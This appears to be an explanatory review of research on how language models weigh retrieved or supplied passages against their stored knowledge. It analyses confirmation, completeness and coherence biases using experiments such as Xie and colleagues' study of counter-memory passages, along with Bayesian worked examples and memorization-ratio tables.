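# How language models weigh conflicting or partial context: confirmation, completeness and coherence biases

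## What are these three biases, and when is a preference for some context a bias?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers questions using both what it learned in training, which is stored in the billions of numbers called its weights, and the text supplied with the question, such as a pasted article, search results or the earlier conversation. These two sources can contradict each other, and the supplied text can contradict itself or cover only part of the question. Researchers have tested such cases since 2023, and several groups report that models favour text that agrees with an answer they already have, text that looks complete and text that reads as coherent. Researchers usually call these preferences biases, but whether the word fits depends on what the model should have done with the text, which is often harder to establish than what it did.

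### One question and its passages

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, an early controlled study of how models handle contradictory text, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT who produced the 1963 film *The Cardinal*. Given only the question, ChatGPT answered Martin Ransohoff and added a few sentences about his career in film and television. The correct answer is Otto Preminger. A model's parametric memory is what it can state without any supplied text ("parameter" is another word for a weight). Xie and colleagues counted ChatGPT's supporting sentences as part of that memory, because the name alone is only the conclusion of whatever the model has stored.

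The context is the text that comes with a question. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a passage in which Preminger is the producer. Such a passage is a counter-memory, meaning that it supports an answer that contradicts the model's parametric memory. The researchers could then give a model the Preminger passage alone or together with the one about Ransohoff.

Both cases involve a knowledge conflict. With the Preminger passage alone, the context contradicts the model's parametric memory, and nothing in the context supports the stored answer. With both passages, the context also contradicts itself. Passages can disagree even when the model has no stored answer, as with two accounts of a football match played after its training ended.

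Outside the laboratory, the passages usually come from a search system, which fetches them and places them in the model's context. Answering with such passages is called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers adopted it because parametric memory contains errors and goes out of date, so the passages are supposed to contradict that memory sometimes. The model has to let some passages override its memory to avoid repeating old mistakes, but if it accepted every passage, it would repeat any falsehood the search returned.

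A slightly different question is whether the same person directed and produced *The Cardinal*. Suppose the search returns only a short note that Otto Preminger directed the film and Tom Tryon starred in it. This context is partial because it names the director but not the producer. A model can abstain, which means declining to answer or pointing out that the available information does not settle the question. It can fill the gap from parametric memory, which yields Ransohoff and therefore a wrong "no". Or it can treat the note as complete, assume that Preminger, the only film-maker mentioned, was also the producer, and answer "yes". That answer happens to be right, so a test that scored only the final answer would miss that the passage does not support it.

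### Three preferences that can come apart

Confirmation bias means giving evidence more weight than it deserves because it agrees with an existing belief or answer. In the film example, a model with this bias would favor the Ransohoff passage over an equally good Preminger passage because its initial answer was Ransohoff.

Coherence bias is the tendency to give a passage more weight because its parts fit together, whether or not it is true. The Ransohoff passage is wrong about the film, but a model with no stored answer might accept it because it reads smoothly.

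Completeness bias is the tendency to give a passage more weight because it reads as a finished whole, whether or not it is true. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), a study of how models choose between retrieved passages and passages that a model wrote, distinguishes sentence completeness from semantic completeness. A passage that breaks off mid-sentence lacks sentence completeness. Even if its last sentence is finished, it lacks semantic completeness when much of its content is missing.

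A few short passages about *The Cardinal*, made up using details from Xie and colleagues' example, illustrate how the properties vary independently.

| Passage | Agrees with the stored answer (Ransohoff) | Parts fit together | Reads as finished | Contains the right producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Ransohoff, a co-founder of the company Filmways, produced the film. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
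| Otto Preminger, a prominent film producer, produced the film and directed it. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Otto Preminger, a co-founder of the company Filmways, produced the film. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The film came out in 1963 and starred Tom Tryon. Its producer was | No producer given | Yes | No | No |
| Otto Preminger directed the film, and Tom Tryon starred in it. | No producer given | Yes | Yes | No |

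The line about Preminger and Tryon reads as finished, but it is only partial context for a question about the producer, whom it doesn't name. Completeness bias concerns how finished a passage looks, while "partial" describes how much of the question it covers. A reader can spot a broken sentence without knowing the question, but has to know the question to notice that the producer is missing.

Coherence is harder to separate from agreement with memory than the table suggests. The line that makes Preminger a co-founder of Filmways comes from entity substitution, which creates a conflicting passage by replacing the answer's name and leaving the rest unchanged. Nothing within the line is contradictory, so it seems incoherent only to a reader who already knows that Filmways was Ransohoff's company. The same is true of Xie and colleagues' own example, in which London, the capital of the USA, has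 the Washington Monument. A model that rejects such a text may be reacting to poor coherence or to a second conflict with its parametric memory, and a researcher cannot tell which from the rejection alone.

### Where the term "confirmation bias" comes from

The term comes from the psychology of human reasoning, where its history begins with an experiment in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. The students had to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them after each set whether it conformed. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspected "goes up in twos" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Every set that goes up in twos also obeys Wason's rule, so the student could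 keep testing such sets indefinitely without discovering the error. Trying 1, 2, 10 would have revealed it, because that set obeys Wason's rule but doesn't go up in twos.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, twenty-two announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Far more of the sets tried by the successful six conflicted with the ideas they were testing. These six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, an average of eight compared with fewer than four for the others. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, a later assessment, describes the paper as making strong claims for human irrationality at a time when rationalist writing dominated the field.

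Wason's students chose their own evidence, but in most experiments on context the researcher gives the model the passages. A different strand of the psychology therefore carries over to models, one of several reviewed in *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998). People give more weight to information that supports their existing beliefs than to information that goes against them. They don't necessarily ignore the opposing evidence, but they are less receptive to it and more inclined to discredit it or explain it away.

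Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" only for case-building that people do unwittingly, including when they have no stake in the outcome. In a model, the term describes a pattern of behaviour in which a passage that agrees with the stored answer influences the model's answer more than an equally good passage that contradicts it. The term doesn't imply that the model has convictions, pride or a wish to be right. Xie and colleagues do write of a model's "internal belief", but they define it by three tests. The model must produce the answer unaided, its supporting text must entail that answer, and it must give the same answer again when that text is its only context. Vicuna-33B, an openly available model of the time, failed the third test on 16.6% of questions from PopQA, the set that includes *The Cardinal*, and Xie and colleagues discarded those questions.

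Nickerson recounts an objection to Wason that also applies to models. Wetherick pointed out in 1962 that a student's choice of numbers does not reveal the reason for it. Someone who proposes 3, 5, 7 may want to confirm "goes up by two" or to eliminate "ascending even numbers". Similarly, a model given both passages may answer Ransohoff because it overweighted the agreeing passage, disregarded both passages, or favoured whichever came first. Separating these explanations requires further experiments that vary one thing at a time.

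The literature also uses "confirmation bias" more loosely. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) takes its definition from Nickerson but studies leading questions, such as asking for the proven health risks of the flavouring MSG instead of asking neutrally whether it is harmful. In that study, the bias is toward the view implied by the user's wording. In this report, the term refers only to a bias toward an answer the model itself already holds.

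### A preference needs a standard before it is a bias

*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic deviation from a norm or from rationality in judgment. The survey lists more than thirty such biases in work on language models, including confirmation bias. Applying the definition requires specifying the norm.

Sometimes it is easy to tell that a preference is a bias. If a model compares two answers and its choice changes when their order is swapped, it is clearly biased, whichever answer is better. A preference for longer answers is harder to judge. Sumita and colleagues measure "verbosity bias" as the share of comparisons in which a model picks the longer answer, minus one half. GPT-3.5 scored 0.096, so it picked the longer answer about 60% of the time. That counts as a bias only if the longer answers were no better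 on average, which the score assumes. Preferences for completeness and coherence are hard to judge for the same reason. A full account often does deserve more weight than a fragment, and a text whose parts do not fit together probably contains an error. These preferences become biases when they are stronger than completeness and coherence justify as evidence of truth.

The user's instruction can also determine which answer is correct. *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (2024) treats the instruction as a source of knowledge alongside context and parametric memory. If an attached passage names Ransohoff as the film's producer, then "Ransohoff" is correct when the user asks who produced the film according to the passage, but a mistake when the user wants to know who really produced it.

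For a user who wants the truth, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory that governs how confidence should change with evidence. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. Prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Nickerson reports that people often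 consider only the top half of the ratio, how well the evidence fits their hypothesis, and forget to ask whether it would fit the alternative equally well. Some psychologists have argued that this omission accounts for much of what is called confirmation bias.

Suppose that only Ransohoff or Preminger could be the producer, and that a model starts out 80% confident in Ransohoff, which is prior odds of 4 to 1. The search then returns a passage in favour of Preminger, and such a passage is nine times as likely to turn up if Preminger was the producer than if Ransohoff was. The likelihood ratio for Ransohoff is therefore 1/9, and the posterior odds are 4/9, a probability of about 31%. An ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner that updates its confidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, would switch to Preminger. If it had started at 95%, the same passage would have lowered its confidence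 to about 68%, and it would have kept its answer. So keeping a stored answer despite contrary evidence can be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that an initially implausible claim needs exceptionally strong evidence to overcome that implausibility.

If the observer also reads an equally reliable passage in favour of Ransohoff, and the two passages are independent of each other, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the odds for Ransohoff are 4 × 9 × 1/9 = 4. The observer ends at 80%, where it began, and answers Ransohoff. Its answer matches the passage that agrees with its prior belief, but it has made no error. A model with confirmation bias would weigh the two passages unequally. If it gave the agreeing passage its full factor of 9 but discounted the opposing one to 3, it would end at odds of 12 to 1, or about 92%, and the extra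 12 percentage points would be the bias.

Real cases are more complicated. Two websites that copied the same mistake are not independent evidence. If a source contradicts something well established, an observer may reasonably give less weight to what it supplies later. A model might also underweight all new evidence, whichever side it favours, which is a separate fault that psychologists call conservatism. Bayes' rule also takes the prior odds as given, and these can be badly wrong. Without any passages, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest, so the answers it did give from memory deserved about 50% confidence on average.

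### What the memorization ratio counts

Most of the early experiments recorded only which answer the model picked. Xie and colleagues offered three options for each question: the stored answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". They summarised the choices with the memorization ratio, a measure they took over from earlier work:

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is the number of times the model gives the stored answer, and f_c is the number of times it gives the contradicting one. If a model answers 100 questions and gives the stored answer 45 times, the contradicting answer 30 times and "uncertain" 25 times, then M = 45 / (45 + 30) = 0.60. Because M excludes "uncertain" responses, a far more cautious model with 6 stored answers, 4 contradicting ones and 90 "uncertain" ones would have the same ratio.

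The ratio measures how often the model favors its stored answer over the counter-memory's, whether or not the stored answer is correct. For *The Cardinal* the stored answer is false, so a higher ratio on questions like it means more errors. Another of Xie and colleagues' questions asks for the capital of the Kingdom of France. The model's stored answer is Paris and the counter-memory argues for Néma, so a higher ratio on questions like this one means fewer errors.

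A memorization ratio of 50% isn't a neutral point either. Suppose an ideal observer must give one answer per question, is 80% confident in each of its stored answers, and sees one passage on each side, equally reliable and independent. The passages cancel out, so it gives the stored answer every time and its ratio is 100%. A model with a ratio of 60% under the same conditions would be relying on its memory less than Bayes' rule warrants. The first reports of confirmation bias in models relied in part on ratios above 50% with one passage on each side, but such a ratio could reflect bias, sound reasoning or even too much deference to the context. To tell these apart, a researcher also has to know how confident the model was before it saw the passages and how much each passage changed that confidence.

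## Does a coherent passage persuade a model where an incoherent one fails?

In 2021 the evidence suggested that models often stick to what they learned in training, even when given a passage that contradicts it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested this with entity substitution, which replaces a name in a passage with another of the same type. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

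Their main model was T5, a language model trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They tested it only on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. A version trained on the Natural Questions set gave the old answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, gave it up to 75% of the time. Even the Natural Questions version rarely gave the new answer in more than half of cases, because it often gave a third answer. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", it answered "the oiled bird".

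On questions from the training set or similar to it, the memorization ratio rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest T5 model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion). Models also relied more on memory if Longpre and colleagues had trained them with poor search results. Adding swapped-name passages to the training cut the ratio on Natural Questions training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. This reliance on memory was therefore at least partly learned from unreliable passages, and a model trained differently might not share it.

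### Swapped names and freshly written passages

Xie and colleagues suspected that the swapped names were themselves part of the problem. Their passage that calls London the capital of the USA still mentions the Washington Monument, which points to the old answer, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Real misinformation is seldom this clumsy. The researchers therefore built contradicting passages in a different way:

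1. They recorded each model's stored answer and supporting passage, as with *The Cardinal*, and dropped the questions it declined to answer.
2. They chose a contradicting answer and had ChatGPT write a passage for it from scratch. On PopQA, which asks about single facts, this was the correct answer if the model had been wrong, and otherwise another name of the same type. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, they reversed the model's answer.
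3. They used a separate language model to check that each passage entailed its answer, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the answer too. On 200 examples that they checked by hand, this model was right 99% of the time.
4. They discarded unstable beliefs, meaning those on which a model changed its answer after reading its own supporting passage.

These filters cut the PopQA questions for Vicuna-33B from 14,267 to 3,787. About half of the questions that passed the other checks were removed because ChatGPT's contradicting passage did not entail the answer it was meant to support. The experiment therefore used only generated passages that clearly supported their answers.

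Xie and colleagues tested eight models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2, Qwen-7B, two sizes of Llama2 and two of Vicuna. They gave each model a single passage that contradicted its stored answer and told it to answer from that passage. On PopQA, models often kept their stored answers when the passage had only a name swapped, and the three closed models (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2) did so most. When the passage was freshly written, the models mostly followed it. The researchers read 50 of the cases where models kept their stored answers despite a freshly written passage, and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, false answers that contradicted common sense, or questions that strongly suggested the stored answer.

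In a related test, the models saw two contradicting passages and none that supported the stored answer. The table gives the memorization ratios.

| Model | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 32.1% |

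On PopQA, every model usually abandoned its stored answer when a passage contradicted it. The StrategyQA results varied much more. Vicuna-7B was the most compliant model on PopQA, but on StrategyQA it kept its stored answer in 44.9% of the cases where it chose a side. ChatGPT wrote contradicting passages for both datasets, so good writing was not enough to make this model change its answer. The results probably differ because a PopQA passage contains the name the model has to copy, while a StrategyQA passage supplies facts from which the model has to work out a yes or no.

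### What else differs between the passages

Xie and colleagues concluded that models are highly receptive to contradicting evidence if it is coherent. Their comparison shows that tests using passages with swapped names underestimate how readily models follow a passage. It is weaker evidence that coherence makes the difference, because the written passages also differed from the swapped ones in several other ways.

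The mention of the Washington Monument makes the London passage incoherent, but it is also evidence for the old answer. A reader who knows where the monument stands could reasonably conclude that "London" is a mistake for "Washington". Such a sentence is more likely to appear if someone garbled a text about the real capital than if London were the capital. A model that answers "Washington" may therefore have drawn a sensible inference from the passage.

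Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show which explanation is right. Llama2-70B resisted swapped names more than Llama2-7B did, and Vicuna-33B more than Vicuna-7B. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences. Stronger memory alone doesn't explain the difference well, because on PopQA the larger models kept their remembered answers against written passages only slightly more often than the smaller ones (3.0% for Llama2-70B and 2.6% for Llama2-7B). Something in the swapped passages probably helped the larger models resist. It could be the incoherence, but larger models also store more facts about the world and would recognise more leftover clues.

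Poor fluency may also explain why models sometimes keep their old answer when a passage has been altered, but the evidence is mixed. In a study by Longpre and colleagues, human graders accepted 84% of the ordinary swaps as grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. When the researchers drew the new names from Wikidata, a public database, the graders accepted 98% of those too, yet T5 still sometimes gave the old answer, especially if the new name was obscure. The researchers also made deliberately nonsensical swaps, such as a passage in which the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. The graders accepted only 16% of these, but T5's response to them varied. On questions similar to those in its training, it kept the old answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a date or number, but accepted nonsensical replacements for people, places and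 organisations more often. On unfamiliar questions, it seldom kept the old answer, whatever the type of swap.

The written passages also contain more support for their answers. The one that makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France adds an official website, a royal palace and the seat of government, whereas the London passage has half a sentence supporting London. Swapped passages can be unclear even to people. When Longpre and colleagues' graders marked the words that answered the question, they picked the swapped-in name 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the right answer in the originals. But such support may have had little effect on older models. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models mostly still answered with a name from the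 passages.

Later work has tended not to separate these differences. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) adopts the coherence finding and treats coherent false paragraphs as a harder case than a single swapped name, but its paragraphs also add persuasive evidence. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow their context, still builds its passages by entity substitution and acknowledges that this method leaves pronouns and abbreviations for the replaced name unchanged.

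Newer models, at least, don't need a well-developed passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single contradicting sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. One sentence, for example, named David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Such a sentence contains no leftover clues and no supporting details that could fit together well or badly. Many of the questions were obscure, so the models may have had no stored answer that conflicted with it. But even for the third of questions whose subjects were most viewed, four of the five models followed the sentence at least 94% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 72% of the time. Jeripity Venkata nevertheless attributes the gap between the 2021 and 2023 findings to coherence. Those findings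 come from very different models, though, and the new experiment didn't include a swapped-name passage.

A model can also follow a passage without believing it. Xie and colleagues told their models to answer from the passage, so a model that followed it was doing as instructed. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use their own knowledge instead, they followed the contradicting sentence in only 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Much of what looks like persuasion in these experiments may therefore be a reasonable guess about what the user wants.

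### Relevance and style in real web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used real web text rather than artificial passages. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find paragraphs on each side. They gave a model one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph and told it to use only the information in them. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the other side, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. They tested Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant.

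Perplexity was the closest to coherence of the properties that Wan and colleagues measured. It is a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model, and smooth, conventional prose tends to have a low score. Perplexity had a small effect on win rates, and the size of the effect varied by model. Readability and the number of different words were unrelated to win rates. The similarity between a paragraph and the question, as calculated by a search model, was strongly related to win rate in every model except GPT-4.

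The researchers also edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Stylistic changes that make a text more credible to people, such as scientific references or a more objective tone, generally made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, as did adding a single sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious.

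Xie and colleagues' written passages may have succeeded partly because they stated their answer so plainly. The effect of that added sentence fits this explanation, since it made the paragraph's position clearer without making the rest of it more coherent. Relevance is a less likely explanation of their result, because the swapped passages were edited versions of text that a model had written in answer to the same question. The web paragraphs don't rule out an effect of coherence, because a text can be predictable word by word and still contradict itself, and ordinary web pages probably contain few contradictions as blatant as the one in the London passage.

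Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on its own, from 1 to 5. These ratings had little relationship with the win rates, so a model's rating of a passage is poor evidence of how much the passage will influence its answer.

### Whether models notice incoherence

A model can favour coherent text only if it can detect incoherence. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human reading. The two stories in a pair are identical except for one stretch near the middle. In one incoherent version, for example, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. In the coherent version she also orders a cheeseburger, but nothing earlier conflicts with it. This design isolates coherence much better than comparing swapped and written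 passages does, although it measures whether a model recognises incoherence, not whether it believes the text.

The researchers tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, two of which reason in writing before they answer. All six assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity. At the end of the critical sentence, the probes distinguished the incoherent stories from the coherent ones with 80% to 96% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. By the end of the story, their accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

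Little of this appeared in the models' explicit judgments. Asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama3.1-70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61, but four of the six models had averages less than a point apart. Asking a true-or-false question instead didn't help. The reasoning models sometimes invented problems, as when Qwen3-8B called it "a bit odd" that a character who goes for walks also does other workouts.

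These results count against the idea that models assess a passage's coherence and deliberately give it credit. They don't rule out that coherence influences answers, because the models' ratings of convincingness in Wan and colleagues' study poorly predicted their choices. The cheeseburger might affect a model's internal processing, and through it a later answer, without affecting a rating. De Langis and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked the models to judge the stories, not to answer questions from them.

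The probes may also be detecting unexpected events rather than incoherence, as de Langis and colleagues point out, and unexpected events are common in coherent stories. This matters for knowledge conflicts because a passage that contradicts what a model has learned, such as one claiming that Néma is the capital of France, is unexpected even when it is coherent. A signal of unexpectedness would therefore not explain why models accept the Néma passage and resist the London one.

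The models' internal signals were also stronger for events that clashed with their setting, such as a man in faded jeans at a formal restaurant, than for characters who acted against their described traits. The researchers suspect that models rely more on general knowledge than on what the story has established. Human reading times did not differ significantly between the two types, but the reading study was not designed to compare them. The Washington Monument, like the jeans, clashes with general knowledge. If models mostly detect this kind of incoherence, the resistance that Xie and colleagues attribute to incoherence may come largely from parametric memory.

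### True fragments, unsupported stories

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families sets of truthful posts about six news events. The posts formed a coherent story that suggested a rumour, but no individual post established it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

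This is closer to a coherence bias than the swapped-name results are, because the models supplied a missing link that made the story coherent and then treated it as a fact. But the posts were chosen as well as arranged, so some of the effect also came from their content. Hu and colleagues found that removing the most influential post from a story lowered belief in the rumour more than removing a random one did.

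They then built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact and could check whether a set of statements proved a claim. Models responded in similar patterns to valid evidence and to evidence that was only suggestive, so a statement's influence on a model doesn't show whether the model has made a mistake. In a test on real events, the researchers told four models whether a checking program had found any single post that directly supported the claim. This made the models' decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate, even though the posts were unchanged.

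## Do models side with evidence that agrees with what they already believe?

When Xie and colleagues gave models only passages that contradicted their stored answers, the models usually abandoned those answers. They did so much less often when the context also included a passage supporting the stored answer. In a question about *The Cardinal*, Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT its own earlier account of Martin Ransohoff and the passage about Otto Preminger, in random order, and asked it to choose between Ransohoff, Preminger and "uncertain". They concluded from such tests that models have a strong confirmation bias. The tests show that a supporting passage has a large effect, but an unbiased reasoner would also respond to one.

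### Passages on both sides

The researchers varied the number of passages on each side. For the larger sets, they added human-written text, such as Wikipedia passages, which supported the correct answer, and had ChatGPT write more passages to balance the sides. The table gives the memorization ratios on PopQA by how many of the passages supported the stored answer.

| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
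|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

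With one passage on each side, ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B chose the contradicting answer more often than their own, and five of the other six models were within nine points of an even split. GPT-4 favoured its own answer most, at 65.4% in the test that varied the number of passages on each side and 61.9% for the same condition in a separate test of passage order. The lower figure is probably the better one, since it lies between GPT-4's results for the two possible orders, but both are above 60%.

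If an even split is the standard, ChatGPT's 43.0% is therefore not evidence of bias. Xie and colleagues base their claim mainly on the contrast with the one-sided test, in which the same models almost always abandoned their stored answers. They add that GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B kept their stored answers about half the time even when two out of three passages contradicted those answers.

The order of the passages mattered more than the label "confirmation bias" would suggest. Xie and colleagues tested four models with each kind of passage first, and found these memorization ratios on PopQA:

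| First passage | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM2 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the stored answer | 46.7% | 60.9% | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Contradicts the stored answer | 40.1% | 62.7% | 72.2% | 82.8% |

ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, while PaLM2 and Llama2-7B strongly favoured whichever came last. Swapping the passages changed how often Llama2-7B kept its stored answer by almost 50 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, it kept that answer 58% of the time, so its preference for its own answer was much weaker than its preference for the last passage. On StrategyQA, however, it kept its stored answer about 85% of the time in either order. Of the four models, only GPT-4 was barely affected by order on both datasets.

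The third factor was the subject's popularity, which PopQA measures by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The models kept their stored answers more often when the question was about a popular entity, and GPT-4 did so in about 80% of cases for the most popular group. Xie and colleagues suggest that models hold these beliefs more strongly because the facts appeared more often in training, and that the stronger belief produces a stronger bias. But a model is also more likely to be right about facts that appeared often in training, so it should take stronger evidence to change those answers.

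### What an unbiased reasoner would do

The ideal observer in the earlier example started out 80% sure of Ransohoff. It switched after reading the Preminger passage alone, but kept its answer when an equally reliable passage for Ransohoff cancelled that one out. Over a hundred such questions, its memorization ratio would rise from 0% to 100% when the supporting passages were added. No model in the experiment changed that much. Sound reasoning produces a large rise from the one-sided test to the two-sided one, so the rise can't establish a bias.

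With the same invented numbers, the observer's confidence in its stored answer is 5%, 31%, 80%, 80% and 97% across the columns of the first table. ChatGPT's ratios were 3.7%, 30.0%, 43.0%, 63.3% and 86.2%, all lower than the observer's confidence. The ratios count choices rather than measure confidence, so the two sets of figures needn't match, but ChatGPT's results are compatible with a model that gives its memory too little weight.

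The results are also compatible with ChatGPT being too stubborn. Before Xie and colleagues filtered the questions, about half of the answers that ChatGPT gave from memory on PopQA were wrong. If the observer starts at 50%, its confidence across the five columns becomes 1%, 10%, 50%, 50% and 90%. ChatGPT's 30.0% with one supporting passage out of three and 63.3% with two out of four then look too high. Whether the model is stubborn or too pliable depends on how sure it should have been before it read anything, which the experiment didn't measure for each question.

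The comparison between the 1-of-2 test (one passage on each side) and the 2-of-4 test (two on each side) does not depend on the model's starting point. A model that weighs both sides equally ends up where it began in either test. But if a model discounts opposing passages, so that each supporting passage multiplies the odds of its stored answer by 9 and each opposing one divides them by only 3, every extra pair triples those odds. On PopQA, the memorization ratio rose from the 1-of-2 test to the 2-of-4 test in seven of the eight models, by 20 points in ChatGPT and 24 in Vicuna-33B. Xie and colleagues also read this rise as confirmation bias, and it is better evidence than the contrast with the one-sided test.

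This evidence is still not conclusive. On StrategyQA, the ratio rose by about 10 points or more in three models but changed by less than two points in the other five, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The added passages were also a different kind of text from the original pair. One side's text came from Wikipedia and the other's from ChatGPT. The Wikipedia passage supports the correct answer, so it would agree with a model whose memory was right and contradict one whose memory was wrong. If models find one kind of text more convincing than the other, the two sides were no longer equally strong.

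### Does a restated belief count as evidence?

A good reply to the Bayesian defence is that the supporting passage in this experiment wasn't new evidence, because the model had written it itself. ChatGPT believed that Ransohoff made the film, so it would have produced the same sentences whether or not he did. An observer that recognised the passage as a copy of its own memory would give it a likelihood ratio of 1. The Preminger passage would then be the only new evidence, so the observer's confidence in Ransohoff would fall to 31% and it would switch, as if the supporting passage were missing. On this view, a model that goes back to Ransohoff has counted one belief twice, once as its starting point and once as evidence.

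The models had no easy way to detect this. The passage was supplied without an author, and the same words from an independent source would have deserved some weight. The same problem arises outside the laboratory, because models are trained on web pages and search systems return them. A retrieved page that agrees with the model may be one from its training data, a copy of such a page, or a separate report that reaches the same conclusion. Only the separate report adds much evidence, and a model can seldom distinguish it from the other two.

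Another test by Xie and colleagues shows how little the supporting passage has to contain. On PopQA, they replaced one of ChatGPT's two passages with just the answer it gave. In one example, the name "Ransohoff" replaced the whole account of his career.

- With both passages intact, ChatGPT chose the stored answer 42.7% of the time and the contradicting one 56.7%.
- With only a bare answer on the supporting side, it chose the stored answer 43.9% of the time and the contradicting one 54.9%.
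- With only a bare answer on the contradicting side, it chose the stored answer 79.9% of the time and the contradicting one 18.8%.

Xie and colleagues see this asymmetry as a further sign of confirmation bias, but part of it is reasonable. ChatGPT already has the details of Ransohoff's career, so removing them should make little difference, whereas the details about Preminger are the reason to take that passage seriously.

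The effect of the bare name is harder to justify. The name adds even less than the passage did, yet ChatGPT kept its answer more than 40% of the time when "Ransohoff" was among the evidence, whereas it mostly followed the contradicting passage when there was no supporting text. Mere exposure to the name can't be the reason, because the multiple-choice options included the stored answer in every version of the test. ChatGPT may have treated the name as a second source's assertion, but an assertion without reasons should count for less than a full passage, and here it counted for just as much.

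### Wrong beliefs and real documents

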